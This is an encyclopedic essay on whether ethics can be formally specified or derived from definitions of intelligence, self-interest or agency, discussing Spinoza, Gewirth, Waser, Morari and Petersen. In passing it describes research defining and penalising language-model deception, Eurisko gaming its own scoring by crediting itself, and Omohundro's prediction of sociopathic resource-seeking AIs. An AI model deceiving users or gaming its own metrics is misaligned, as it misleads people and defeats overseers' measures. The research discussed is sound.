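# Whether ethical requirements can be formally specified and derived from definitions

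## The difference between specifying ethics and deriving it

Formal work on ethics has two aims. Specification means stating what a system must or must not do, precisely enough that someone can check its behaviour against the statement. Derivation means reaching a requirement by valid steps from stated premises. Philosophers attempted derivations long before computers existed. Baruch Spinoza modelled his *Ethics* (1677) on Euclid's geometry, with definitions, axioms and numbered propositions. The subject gained a practical side with machine ethics, which tries to build machines that can reason about right and wrong, and with research on making powerful AI systems act as people would want. Some writers have hoped to achieve both aims at once by defining intelligence, self-interest or agency so exactly that ethical requirements would follow.

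Specifying an ethical requirement is different from deriving it. For the requirement not to deceive the user, specifying means saying exactly which acts count as deceiving, while deriving means proving, from something else, that an assistant ought not to perform those acts. Philosophers who study deception already separate the two. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, goes through seven definitions of deceiving and leaves aside whether deceiving is wrong.

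### Saying what counts as deceiving

The traditional definition of deceiving is intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. One dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", is too broad because it leaves out intention. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. By the dictionary definition she has deceived him, even though she didn't intend to.

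Hard cases remain. Michael persuades Gertrude that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is. He is wrong, but he never believed his claim was false. A parent who lets a child go on believing in Santa Claus causes no new belief. Deceiving also doesn't require a false sentence. John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. Mary, who had a date with Valentino the night before, answers truthfully that he has had mononucleosis for two weeks.

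Researchers who study language models have faced the same choices and made them differently. Suppose a model mistakenly cites a paper that does not exist. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts this as deception because it defines deception as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whatever the cause. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) excludes ordinary error. *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intention, but it does require the false belief to lead to outcomes in line with the system's objectives. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to mislead.

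Intention and belief seem hard to check in a machine, so *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines both through behaviour. A system believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. It intentionally causes the outcomes that give it sufficient reason to choose its policy over another. One system deceives a second about a proposition when it intentionally causes the second system's decision, the second falsely believes the proposition, and the first does not believe it. Anyone who can rerun the systems under altered conditions can test each of these conditions.

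It is also possible to leave the speaker's mind out and measure the listener. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, do this with a score that they call belief misalignment:

R = (1/n) × (‖φ − b_n‖ − ‖φ − b_0‖)

Here φ is the list of facts, each written as 0 or 1, b_0 is the listener's beliefs before the speaker says anything, b_n is the listener's beliefs after n utterances, and the bars denote the sum of the distances between belief and fact. If a seller's house is small and has no garage, φ is (0, 0) for "spacious" and "garage". A buyer who starts undecided, at (0.5, 0.5), is at a distance of 1 from the truth. The seller says the house is quite spacious, and the buyer moves to (0.9, 0.5), a distance of 1.4. The score for that one utterance is 0.4.

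When 20 people rated 60 such dialogues, this score tracked their ratings better than four other measures did, with a correlation of 0.79 against 0.58 for the weakest. The score therefore comes fairly close to what people mean by deceiving, but it would also give 0.4 to a seller who had honestly misread the floor plan, and zero to one who noticed that the buyer wrongly expected a garage and kept quiet.

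Requirements of this kind are already in use, in looser wording. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, describes deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if they understood what was happening. Mary's answer to John would break the rule, which expressly covers "technically true statements" and selective emphasis. Playing a role at the user's request would not break it, and neither would explaining what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works.

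Nobody in this line of work had to prove that deceiving is wrong. Abdulhai and colleagues then trained a small language model with their deception score as a penalty, and on the house-selling task it scored 77.6 per cent lower than the standard instruction-tuned version. They needed only a numerical score to do this. The constitution gives ordinary reasons for honesty, but they do not amount to a derivation.

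### Proving that one ought not to deceive

Now the other way round. Here is a short derivation:

1. Nobody ought to treat a user in a way that the user would refuse if they understood it.
2. To deceive a user is to treat the user in such a way.
3. So nobody ought to deceive a user.

The argument is valid, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. It stays valid whether or not silence counts as deceiving, and whatever one decides about Michael and the bridge. A derivation can therefore be valid even when the specification is unsettled.

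A valid argument can still have a false premise, however. "Whatever pleases the user does not deceive the user; flattery pleases the user; so flattery does not deceive the user" is valid, but its first premise is false. An argument is sound when it is valid and all its premises are true, and only soundness guarantees a true conclusion. In a formal system, axioms are the sentences accepted without proof, and theorems are the sentences that follow from them. Calling a sentence an axiom describes its role in the system and is not evidence that the sentence is true.

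In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) proved that lying is prohibited using Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is software that checks each step of a formal proof. Singh started with a deontic logic, a formal logic with operators for obligation and permission, and added Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law as an axiom. The formula says that one should act only on a maxim that one could will everyone to act on. Singh defines a maxim as a combination of circumstances, an act and a goal. The axiom prohibits any maxim that would fail to reach its goal if everyone adopted it.

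The proof also needs a definition of a lie and an assumption about trust. A lie is defined as a maxim whose act is to knowingly utter a falsehood and whose goal requires that someone believe it. The assumption is that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody will believe it. If everyone adopts the liar's maxim, then everyone utters the falsehood, nobody believes it, and the goal fails, so the maxim is prohibited. A joke is permissible by the same test, because its goal does not require belief.

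Isabelle has checked that the conclusion follows from what Singh typed in. Using a companion program that searches for models and counterexamples, Singh also checked that the original logic did not already contain Kant's principle and that adding it produced no contradiction. Consistency matters because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system would prove lying both prohibited and permitted. Singh had to restrict the principle after finding that it leads to inconsistency if it also covers degenerate maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast".

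But Isabelle cannot check whether Kant's principle is true, whether people really would stop believing, or whether the formula labelled "lie" matches what English speakers call lying. Singh calls the definition thin. It covers only uttered falsehoods, so the theorem does not apply to Mary's answer to John, and anyone who wanted the full requirement not to deceive would still have to specify most of it.

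Derivation still depends on specification, because a theorem about false promises or murder is of no use until someone recognises a case of one. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, derives that false promising is impermissible from the same Kantian principle and three factual premises about promises and belief, but concedes that the method presupposes a proper description of the act. If a murder is described as destroying a collection of cells, which is accurate, the maxim might pass.

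### Three things a definition can do

Much of the debate depends on derivations from definitions, and people offer definitions for different purposes. A descriptive definition reports how speakers use a word. The traditional definition of deceiving is descriptive, so cases where it may not match usage, such as the bridge and Santa Claus, count as objections to it.

A stipulative definition gives a word a meaning and makes no claim about earlier use. *Definitions* (2008), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, invents the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. We can then be certain that raimexes are rational without observing one, but the definition doesn't establish whether any exist or whether you are one. *AI Deception* stipulates openly, granting that "deception" typically implies intent but using "AI deception" without that implication. Many technical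 definitions respect a word's central uses and stipulate the rest. Belief misalignment is probably best read this way, since its makers tested it against human ratings but did not require a perfect match.

"Water is H2O" is a different kind of statement, a claim about what water is. Chemists discovered it by studying water, and people had used the word competently for centuries without knowing it. A philosopher might similarly claim that goodness is whatever sustains cooperation. That claim may be true, but the meaning of "good" is not enough to establish it, so it cannot be used to prove ethics from definitions without further evidence. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell tried to derive arithmetic from definitions and logical laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their definitions had to capture the meaning of the arithmetical terms for this purpose. A discovery like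 "water is H2O" would not have been enough. In practice, the most common problem is that an author stipulates a meaning for a word at the start but is using its everyday sense by the end.

### Two kinds of ought

A descriptive sentence describes how things are, were or will be, as in "the seller caused the buyer to believe that the house was spacious". A normative sentence states what ought to be done, what is permitted, or what is good or bad, as in "the seller ought not to have done that". Hume's Law is the thesis that no normative sentence follows from descriptive sentences alone.

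"Do not deceive the user" can be read as "the assistant ought not to deceive the user", where "ought not" is normative. Ideally, the rest would be purely descriptive, so that two people with different morals could agree on whether a given reply was deceptive. The definitions in the research papers aim for this, but people don't always write definitions this way. Anthropic's explanation of manipulation, which its constitution discusses alongside deception, refers to influence through "illegitimate means", and applying that phrase requires a view about which means are legitimate.

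The word "ought" has two uses that are easy to confuse. An instrumental ought applies only to someone who has a certain goal. If you want customers to come back, you ought not to deceive them, but a swindler who only wants their money ought, instrumentally, to deceive them more smoothly. A moral ought applies whatever one's goals, so the swindler ought not to deceive customers even if he doesn't care about them. Proving an instrumental ought therefore doesn't prove a moral one. Anthropic gives both kinds of reason for honesty. It calls honesty a core part of human ethics, and it also argues that a model that talks with so many people would lose their trust by telling lies that each looked harmless.

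### Tautology and begging the question

Critics of derivations from definitions charge that they are tautological and that they beg the question, often making both charges together. Strictly, a tautology is a sentence that is true by virtue of its logical form, such as "either the assistant deceived the user or it did not". In this debate, people also use the word loosely for a sentence that is true by definition alone. An argument begs the question when it uses a premise that only someone who already accepts the conclusion has reason to grant.

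Imagine a nurse who thinks it right to tell a dying patient a comforting falsehood, and try two arguments on the nurse.

Suppose we define "deceiving" as wrongly giving someone a false belief. It follows that deceiving is wrong. A nurse who thinks it isn't wrong to tell a patient a comforting falsehood can accept this conclusion and still tell it, because under this definition the falsehood is not deceiving. The conclusion is a tautology in the loose sense of being true by definition, and it does not rule out any act.

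*One ought never to give anyone a false belief on purpose. Deceiving is giving someone a false belief on purpose. So one ought never to deceive.* This conclusion has content, and it implies that the nurse acts wrongly. But the first premise is only the conclusion with "deceive" replaced by its definition, and the nurse has no reason to accept it. The premise isn't a tautology either, because the nurse can deny it without misusing any word.

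Whether a sentence is a tautology depends on what makes it true, while whether an argument begs the question depends on whom it is meant to persuade. The earlier argument from consent does somewhat better with the nurse, who may well accept its first premise because of what happens in operating theatres, before thinking about lies at all. A tautology need not beg any question or be trivial. If Frege and Russell were right, all of arithmetic is tautologous in the loose sense, and plenty of it is surprising. A tautologous conclusion needs more content, whereas a question-begging premise needs independent support. A proof assistant would accept both of the arguments put to the nurse, because both are valid.

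### The positions

Some hold that an intelligent agent that saw its own interests clearly would have to treat others well, an idea with a precursor in Thomas Hobbes. The philosopher Alan Gewirth held that simply being an agent commits one to respecting the freedom and well-being of others. Defenders of Hume's Law hold that no moral conclusion follows from facts alone. Singh and Olson start from an explicitly moral axiom and derive particular duties from it, while Selmer Bringsjord and other machine ethics researchers write the requirements themselves as rules in logic. Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "Friendly AI" means a powerful AI whose goals are, and remain, good for humanity, and he would define friendliness in terms of what humans value.

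## The case that ethics follows from intelligence and self-interest

Arguments that derive ethics from intelligence and self-interest start with claims about agents, for instance that they try to stay in existence or pursue goals, and end with concern for others. They introduce a word like "good" or "ethical" along the way, though not all at the same step.

### Spinoza on self-preservation and the shared good

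In the *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza starts from the claim that everything strives to stay in existence. These are the main steps, with the part and proposition where each stands:

1. Each thing, so far as it is in itself, strives to persist in its own being (III.6).
2. This striving is the thing's actual essence (III.7).
3. "Good" means what we certainly know to be useful to us (IV, definition 1), and we call a thing good when it helps to preserve our being (IV.8, proof).
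4. "Virtue" means the same as power (IV, definition 8), so the more people strive and are able to preserve their own being, the more virtue they have (IV.20).
5. So far as people live by reason, what they strive for is to understand (IV.26).
6. So far as people live by reason, they agree in nature, and nothing is more useful to a person than someone else who lives this way (IV.35 and its first corollary).
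7. So a person who lives by reason will strive to bring others to live by reason too.
8. So the good that such a person wants for himself, he will also want for others (IV.37).

Self-interest turns into concern for others at step 6. Spinoza thinks passions set people against each other, as when two people love something that only one of them can own. Understanding is different because everyone can have it at once (IV.36). In Part III he holds that a mind is active so far as its ideas are adequate and passive so far as they are not. People who live by reason therefore act from their own nature, which they share. They also make better allies, and Spinoza thinks everyone needs allies because he takes it as an axiom that for anything in nature there is something stronger that can destroy it.

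Steps 3 and 4 introduce the value words by definition. In the preface to Part IV, Spinoza writes that good and bad "indicate no positive quality in things regarded in themselves". His example is music, which is good for a melancholy person, bad for a mourner and neither for someone who is deaf. He keeps the words because people want a model of human nature to aim at and need a name for whatever brings them closer to it. The proof of proposition 20 relies entirely on the definition of virtue as power. The final conclusion is worded as a description of what a reasonable person will want for others. The answer to anyone who asks why they ought to be reasonable is that reason is the best way to do what they are already trying to do.

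### Waser and ethics as an attractor

In 2008 the AI researcher Mark Waser proposed that ethical behaviour is an attractor in the state space of intelligent behaviour. A state space is the set of states a system can be in. An attractor is a state or group of states that the system moves towards from nearby starting points and returns to after a small push. A marble that starts anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, so the bottom is an attractor. With two bowls there are two attractors, and where the marble ends up depends on where it starts.

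In Waser's proposal, the states are ways of behaving. A system with goals drops behaviour that hinders them and keeps behaviour that helps, and Waser thinks this leads towards cooperation. In *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008), Ben Goertzel applied the idea to whole societies. He argued that societies are unlikely to survive unless they adopt ethical, cooperative behaviour, and that a new society is likely to develop its own form of it as it grows.

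Goertzel, also an AI researcher, thought that Waser had left "ethics" rather vague, and defined an ethics as a code of social behaviour that an agent could adopt or not without immediate disaster. The agent must be able to reason about what it would do without the code, and the code must lead it to do things that it believes it would not otherwise do and that it believes will benefit others. When Goertzel was five, he gave his sister the toy he was most enjoying and remarked that it sometimes feels good to do something for someone else that you don't want to do. That seems to meet the definition. On this reading, the attractor claim is that a society that *almost* has ethics will eventually get it. It doesn't follow that every society will end up ethical, because other attractors may exist, and Goertzel expected even the weaker claim to hold only among agents of roughly equal ability.

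Waser's own argument concerns the individual agent. The researcher Steve Omohundro had predicted that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would probably behave "like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources". Waser gave this reply in 2008 and restated it in two later papers, *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2009) and *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014):

1. An intelligent agent has goals and acts to achieve them.
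2. Other agents can help it or get in its way.
3. An agent that has no concern for others generally does well only for a short time, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches".
4. An agent with adequate foresight will realise this and take it into account.
5. So any sufficiently advanced intelligence will behave ethically, and lapses come from a lack of foresight or intelligence.

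Suppose two agents have the same goals, and each can gain 10 units at once by cheating a partner, which would end a partnership worth 3 units a month. An agent that looks two months ahead will cheat, because 10 is more than the 6 it would lose. An agent that looks a year ahead won't, because it would lose 36.

Waser offers human beings as proof that it can. Following the political scientist James Q. Wilson, he tries to explain why most people restrain their appetites most of the time, even where nobody would stop them. Part of his answer comes from the primatologist Frans de Waal, who describes humans as obligatorily gregarious, meaning that we live in groups because we could not survive alone.

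In 2010 Waser condensed the reasoning into three statements for an agent to make about itself. First, the agent wants what it wants. Second, it recognises that it needs a community, that ethics is the community's most rational way to advance everyone's goals, and that a rational community will punish anyone who isn't ethical, if only by withholding help. Third, it will therefore be ethical, so as to get assistance, avoid interference and achieve its own goals. The resulting ought is instrumental, because the agent's reason for being ethical is to get more of what it wants. But Waser also gave a general rule that one should advance all conscious and willed goals, counting other people's equally with one's own. This rule goes further than the three statements, because an agent could accept all three and still give other people's goals only as much weight as it needs to keep their cooperation.

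The two later papers introduce value at other points in the argument. In 2009 Waser proposed extending the definition of intelligence to include the "desire to live and work together in an inclusive community" and to improve life for all. An agent that is intelligent in this sense is well disposed towards others by definition. In 2014 Waser adopted the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition of morality, which defines it by its function, "to suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible". An agent that wants cooperative social life has reason to do whatever makes it possible.

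Waser applies this to David Hume's complaint that writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how the two are connected. According to Waser, an intention connects them. Once a system intends to make cooperation possible, facts about what promotes cooperation determine what it ought to do next. Waser agrees that no set of facts could determine this without an intention.

The 2014 paper also sketches how to measure morality. Waser lists subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose: self-improvement, rationality and integrity, preventing fraud, survival, efficiency, community, and reproduction. On this account, the moral value of an action is its effect on how well *other* individuals can fulfil these subgoals.

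By this time Waser was relying less on intelligence alone. He still held that a diverse group of agents outperforms a single huge one, so sociability will eventually win even if nobody can threaten the AI. But he accepted that a poorly designed system could behave like a sociopath for long enough to matter. He therefore wanted to build in moral emotions that the system could not edit, just as people mostly can't edit their guilt and shame. He took his warning from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko could write and score its own rules, and one rule earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

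### Pernar and the good as fitness

In 2009 Stefan Pernar argued that any sufficiently rational mind will recognise compassion as a value. He based this on a theory of goodness that he also defends in *Benevolence*. Food tastes good to us, he says, although it has no goodness of its own. Ancestors who didn't enjoy overeating when they had the chance did not survive the winter, so the enjoyment is simply what natural selection left behind. Moral beliefs are similar. The ones people hold are the ones that have not died out yet. The argument then runs:

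1. What people call good is what natural selection has left.
2. So the good is what increases fitness.
3. Compassion increases fitness, at least in the long run.
4. A rational agent prefers existing to not existing.
5. It can want this as a maxim for everyone only if the maxim includes others, so its goal becomes to ensure continued co-existence.
6. A self-improving AI avoids counterfeit utility, so it will treat a goal that conflicts with compassion as faulty and reinterpret it.
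7. So any sufficiently rational mind will value compassion.

For step 3, Pernar quotes Charles Darwin's remark that a tribe whose members are sympathetic and ready to help one another would defeat other tribes, even though high moral standards give each member little or no advantage over the rest of the tribe. He adds that the major religious traditions arrived at compassion separately. Step 5 borrows from Kant. Step 6 uses Omohundro's term "counterfeit utility" for a high score that an agent gets without achieving what the score was meant to measure, as Eurisko's rule did. Pernar thinks a goal whose pursuit eventually destroys the agent is irrational for a similar reason, since the agent then can't achieve anything more.

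The argument stops being descriptive between steps 1 and 2, where "what people call good" becomes "the good". However, Pernar doesn't claim to derive an ought from facts alone. He says that overcoming Hume's objection takes two basic acts of will, the desire to exist and the desire to be rational, and that everything else follows from them.

If goodness is fitness, how an AI would treat us depends greatly on step 3. In *Benevolence*, Pernar warns that a system with the goal "do good" might read it as "increase fitness" and turn all available matter into computing hardware. He therefore proposes a goal that explicitly mentions people. The system should minimise involuntary human suffering, direct unavoidable suffering towards growth, and repay voluntary suffering that helps someone grow with at least as much joy. If lasting fitness requires compassion, as he argued in 2009, a system wouldn't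 need these instructions.

Goertzel (2004), in *Universal Ethics*, had made a similar argument but did not derive values from it. His premise is that patterns tend to continue once they have appeared. He treats minds as bundles of patterns, so he infers that a mind will tend to act in ways that preserve other minds with many of the same patterns. This would explain why people are more compassionate towards those who resemble them. Goertzel calls the result a descriptive ethics and says that anyone who wants guidance from it must add values. He adds freedom, growth and joy, and concludes that the best amount of compassion is somewhere between none and the maximum, because complete compassion would preserve every existing pattern and leave no room for new ones.

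### Morari's theses

Morari (2026), in *Intelligence Entails Ethics*, makes the most ambitious recent argument of this kind. His target is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary superintelligence that turns everything, people included, into paperclips. Morari holds that such a machine is a logical contradiction:

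1. Intelligence is a goal-directed system's capacity to pursue its goals effectively, by adaptive action, in complex environments. (Definition)
2. How well a system can control the world depends on how accurate and complex its internal representation of the world is. (Thesis 1)
3. An accurate enough representation of a complex world includes the system itself, as a part of that world that depends on the rest. (Thesis 2)
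4. Such a representation necessarily produces ethical cognition, "understood as concern for the integrity" of whatever larger systems one belongs to. (Thesis 3)
5. A gap between ethical knowledge and ethical action is a lack of intelligence. (Thesis 3a)
6. No physical intelligence can fully absorb or replace its environment, so its dependence is permanent. (Thesis 4)
7. A complex enough system can't have just one goal. It must have competing subgoals, and coordinating them takes something functionally equivalent to ethical reasoning. (Thesis 5)
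8. So ethical cognition is a permanent feature of any sufficiently powerful intelligence in the real world.

Morari takes the definition from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in animals and machines. He answers the charge that it guarantees the conclusion by saying that it only completes the definition his opponents already use.

Thesis 1 distinguishes control from destruction. To control chemical processes, a system has to represent chemistry. A virus can kill a whole population of hosts, but because it represents nothing, it can't direct what happens afterwards. Thesis 2 is about accuracy, and Morari says explicitly that it is not a moral claim. An economic model that leaves out the economist's own interventions is incomplete. Similarly, a system that leaves itself out of its picture of the world will adopt plans that undermine their own preconditions.

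Morari moves from facts to values in Thesis 3. It holds that a system that depends on an ecosystem will compute that destroying the ecosystem would damage its own goals, and that a system that lives among other agents will compute that some cooperative strategies do better than pure exploitation. Morari calls this "accurate self-interested reasoning" and denies that it is altruism. The argument is descriptive until Morari uses the phrase "understood as", which makes it ethical by letting concern for whatever one depends on count as ethical cognition. As suggestive evidence, Morari mentions that people have gradually extended moral concern from the tribe to the nation, the species and beyond, and that nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

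Thesis 3a deals with people who act against what they know. Smokers know that smoking kills but continue to smoke, and companies employ ecologists while destroying ecosystems. Morari defines intelligence as effective action, so he counts knowledge that fails to guide action as a defect of intelligence. In the smoker, the part of the mind that holds this knowledge is poorly integrated with the part where addiction drives behaviour. He draws on the biologist Michael Levin, who describes intelligence as the coordination of parts towards common goals at every scale. Cancer is, on that description, a comparable failure among cells. On this view, a superintelligence would be far better integrated than any person, so the gap between what it knows and what it does would be much smaller.

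Spinoza also describes people who see the better course and follow the worse. He holds that only a stronger, contrary emotion can overcome an emotion (IV.7). Knowledge of good and evil is itself an emotion, a pleasure or pain that we are conscious of (IV.8), so a stronger one can overcome it. Waser instead blames this weakness on poor foresight. But a smoker who knows exactly what will happen doesn't lack foresight, so Morari's thesis covers a case that Waser's explanation leaves out.

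Thesis 4 addresses the objection that a superintelligence could stop depending on anything else by gradually replacing everything around it with extensions of itself. Morari replies with Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. Morari thinks that weather, turbulence and evolution are like this and that they are mixed in with everything else. A system that took over such a process would still have to wait to see what happened.

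In Thesis 5, Morari reaches ethics by a second route, from a system's need to coordinate its own subgoals. Nobody can pursue "maximise profit" directly. A company splits it into cutting costs, raising quality and expanding the market, and its departments then come into conflict because the split ignored some of the ways these tasks affect one another. A system running a planet would have far more subgoals and more conflicts. It would need ways to weigh the short term against the long term and one domain against another, and Morari says that these are functionally equivalent to what we call ethics. This is the second time Morari gives an ethical name to a descriptive claim, in this case one about coordination.

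Morari also considers a system well integrated around a narrow, selfish goal, like a sociopathic chief executive. He answers that such a person's power comes from thousands of other people, and that when they are exploited long enough, staff leave, partners defect and regulators step in. His examples are Enron, WeWork and Theranos. On this argument, a narrow goal limits how powerful a system can become.

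He acknowledges that several steps still need formal treatment, including the claims that dividing a goal always produces conflict and that irreducible processes are everywhere. He also cautions that a superintelligence with better ethics than ours might make wise decisions that people would experience as catastrophic.

### Petersen on learning one's final goals

Spinoza, Waser and Morari all rely on the agent needing something from the world around it. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, relies on the agent not knowing exactly what it wants. The philosopher Steve Petersen takes most of his premises from Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the paperclip maximizer famous:

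1. Typical final goals are underspecified.
2. A system has to learn an underspecified final goal.
3. The best way to learn a final goal is to seek coherence among one's beliefs and goals.
4. Coherence requires consistency with one's own future goals.
5. It also requires consistency with the goals of one's successors, including copies and descendants.
6. It extends backwards too, to the intentions of one's predecessors, including one's human designers.
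7. Seeking coherence among everyone's goals in order to form one's own is ethical reasoning.
8. So a superintelligence that has to learn complex goals will by and large be ethical.

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves many questions open, such as whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips in a computer simulation, and whether clips count if nobody is left to use them. No programmer could settle all such questions in advance, so an AI system with this goal would have to work out the answers itself.

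Learning a final goal looks impossible, however, and Petersen calls this difficulty Hume's dilemma. If the system corrects its goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the system has learned nothing. Petersen answers that coherence can serve as a standard without being a goal. Coherence rules out wanting both to make clips under 20 nanometres and not to make them, and it rules out wanting to make clips from a material that one believes doesn't exist, but it doesn't determine what a system aims at.

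One method that Bostrom considers works this way. The system isn't given a fixed utility function, a rule that assigns a value to every possible state of the world. It considers many such functions and weights each by the probability that it is the right one:

V(w) = Σ P(U is right | w) × U(w)

Here w is a possible world, U is a candidate utility function, and the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose one candidate counts every paperclip and the other counts only clips that someone could use. World A has a million usable clips, while world B has ten million clips and no people. If the system is 95 per cent confident that only usable clips count, A is worth 1 million and B is worth 0.05 × 10 million, or half a million, so it prefers A. At 50 per cent, B would be worth 5 million and the system would prefer B. So what it learns about why anyone wanted paperclips affects what it tries to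 bring about. Petersen grants that nobody knows how to specify the test for which function is right.

Step 4 draws on an example from Derek Parfit. Someone with Future Tuesday Indifference cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines such a woman, Hortense, who books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that her goals are incoherent over time, and that a coherent plan needs the cooperation of one's future selves.

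For software, the boundary between a future self and someone else is unclear, because a program can copy itself, swap memories and change bodies. Bostrom suggests it may make more sense to tell such agents apart by their values, as "teleological threads". Petersen adds that a system directing its successors towards its goals will see that its predecessors directed it towards theirs. It can work out why people wanted paperclips and aim at useful ones. If its designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on an office supply store, the system will see that her goals also have a history and are not sharply separate from other people's. Once it has taken in many conflicting goals, it will look for the most coherent way to combine them.

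Petersen's argument passes from fact to value at step 7, where he says that this "plausibly just is ethical reasoning". He accepts Allan Gibbard's counterexample to the view, held by some Kantians, that coherence alone makes an agent ethical: a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to maximise suffering. He therefore needs the further premise that a superintelligence will see no sharp lines between agents.

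Petersen also points out a gap in his argument. Someone might specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the tolerances, and a system with such a simple goal would have nothing to learn. He is inclined to think no superintelligence could have such a goal, but he isn't sure, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

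## The case that ethics follows from being an agent

Petersen's argument may not cover agents with very simple goals. Alan Gewirth wanted an argument that would hold for every agent, whatever its goals and however little it cared about anyone else. His argument, published in *Reason and Morality* (1978), starts only from the fact that someone acts for a purpose.

### Gewirth's argument

An agent, in Gewirth's sense, acts by its own unforced choice in order to bring about something it wants. He calls anyone who does this, or can be expected to, a "prospective purposive agent". The argument runs in the first person:

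1. I do something voluntarily, for a purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. Freedom and well-being are necessary for achieving any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that I have a right to them.
6. The ground of this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
7. So I must hold that every other agent with purposes has the same right.

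"Good" in step 2 means only "worth achieving" by the agent's own standard. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* gives the example of a burglar, who regards breaking into a house as good in this sense. "Freedom" means controlling one's behaviour by one's own informed and unforced choice. "Well-being" has three levels. Basic well-being covers life, health and what sustains them, such as food and shelter. The next level, which Gewirth calls nonsubtractive, covers what keeps an agent from losing abilities it already has, such as not being robbed or slandered. Additive well-being covers what increases those abilities, including education, income and self-esteem. Step 3 is most convincing for the basic level, since people achieve many purposes without much money or self-esteem.

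The conclusion is the Principle of Generic Consistency, which requires every agent to act "in accord with the generic rights of your recipients" as well as its own. Recipients are the people an action affects, and generic rights are the rights to freedom and well-being. The principle also requires agents to help people who can't secure these goods for themselves, if they can do so without comparable loss to themselves. When rights conflict, the one more necessary for action usually takes priority, so an agent must save a drowning child even if doing so ruins the agent's clothes.

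Gewirth calls his method dialectical because he presents steps 2 to 7 as claims that each agent must accept from its own viewpoint, rather than asserting them himself. He argues that an agent who rejects them contradicts what it has already accepted by acting. An argument that starts from someone's belief in utilitarianism is also dialectical, but that person can avoid its conclusion by giving up utilitarianism. Nobody can give up being an agent and still act, so Gewirth calls his own method dialectically *necessary*.

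This is how Gewirth hoped to get around Hume's Law. His premises are judgements that agents must make, not just facts about agents. The conclusion has the same form, so the argument shows at most that every rational agent must *think* all agents have these rights. He thought this made no practical difference, because what a rational agent ought to do is what it is justified in thinking it ought to do.

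### From needing something to having a right to it

Many critics think the argument breaks at step 5. Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, defends this step by supposing that an agent denies having the right, and deriving a contradiction:

1. I must have freedom and well-being.
2. Suppose I deny that I have a right to them.
3. Then I must deny that other people ought to refrain from interfering with them.
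4. So other people may interfere with them.
5. So it is permissible that I do not have them, which contradicts 1.

At this stage the right is "prudential", meaning that only the agent's own purposes justify it. It becomes a moral right when the agent has to grant it to others too.

The philosopher Martin Golding replied that he did not understand what a prudential right was. He thought that self-interested people could speak of rights only after agreeing to cooperate. Gewirth answered that slaves claim rights against masters with whom they have no agreement. Golding also doubted that lines 1 and 5 contradict each other, because he took "must" in line 1 to express a need and "permissible" in line 5 to express moral permission. Gewirth insisted that both words are prudential and that the agent's own needs are the standard for both.

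Golding's best objection was that an amoralist can decline to talk about rights, neither asserting nor denying that they have any, so line 2 does not apply to them. Gewirth had already raised this objection in *Reason and Morality*. He agreed that it would be conclusive if an agent could do without words like "ought", but he thought no agent could. Suppose something threatens my life, and I can save myself only by doing X. Unless I am irrational, I must accept that I ought to do X. So I ought to be free to do X, and other people therefore ought not to stop me.

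The claim that "other people ought not to stop me" can mean two things. It can mean that my purposes require them to keep out of my way, which is true but gives them no reason to do so. Or it can mean that they have a reason to keep out of my way, which doesn't follow from my needing them to. A burglar needs the owner of the house to stay asleep, but that gives the owner no reason to do so. If Gewirth measures every "must", "ought" and "may" by my purposes, his contradiction is real. But then all I have to grant at step 7 is that *your* purposes require me to keep out of *your* way, and I can grant that and still get in your way.

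Bernard Williams made much the same objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He wrote that one person's reasons "are not in themselves reasons for another's doing anything". He also argued that if not wanting interference gave me a right to my freedom, the same reasoning would give me a right to the success of every project I have. He thought I could want others to leave me alone without making any rule about it, and so regard their interference as neither permitted nor forbidden.

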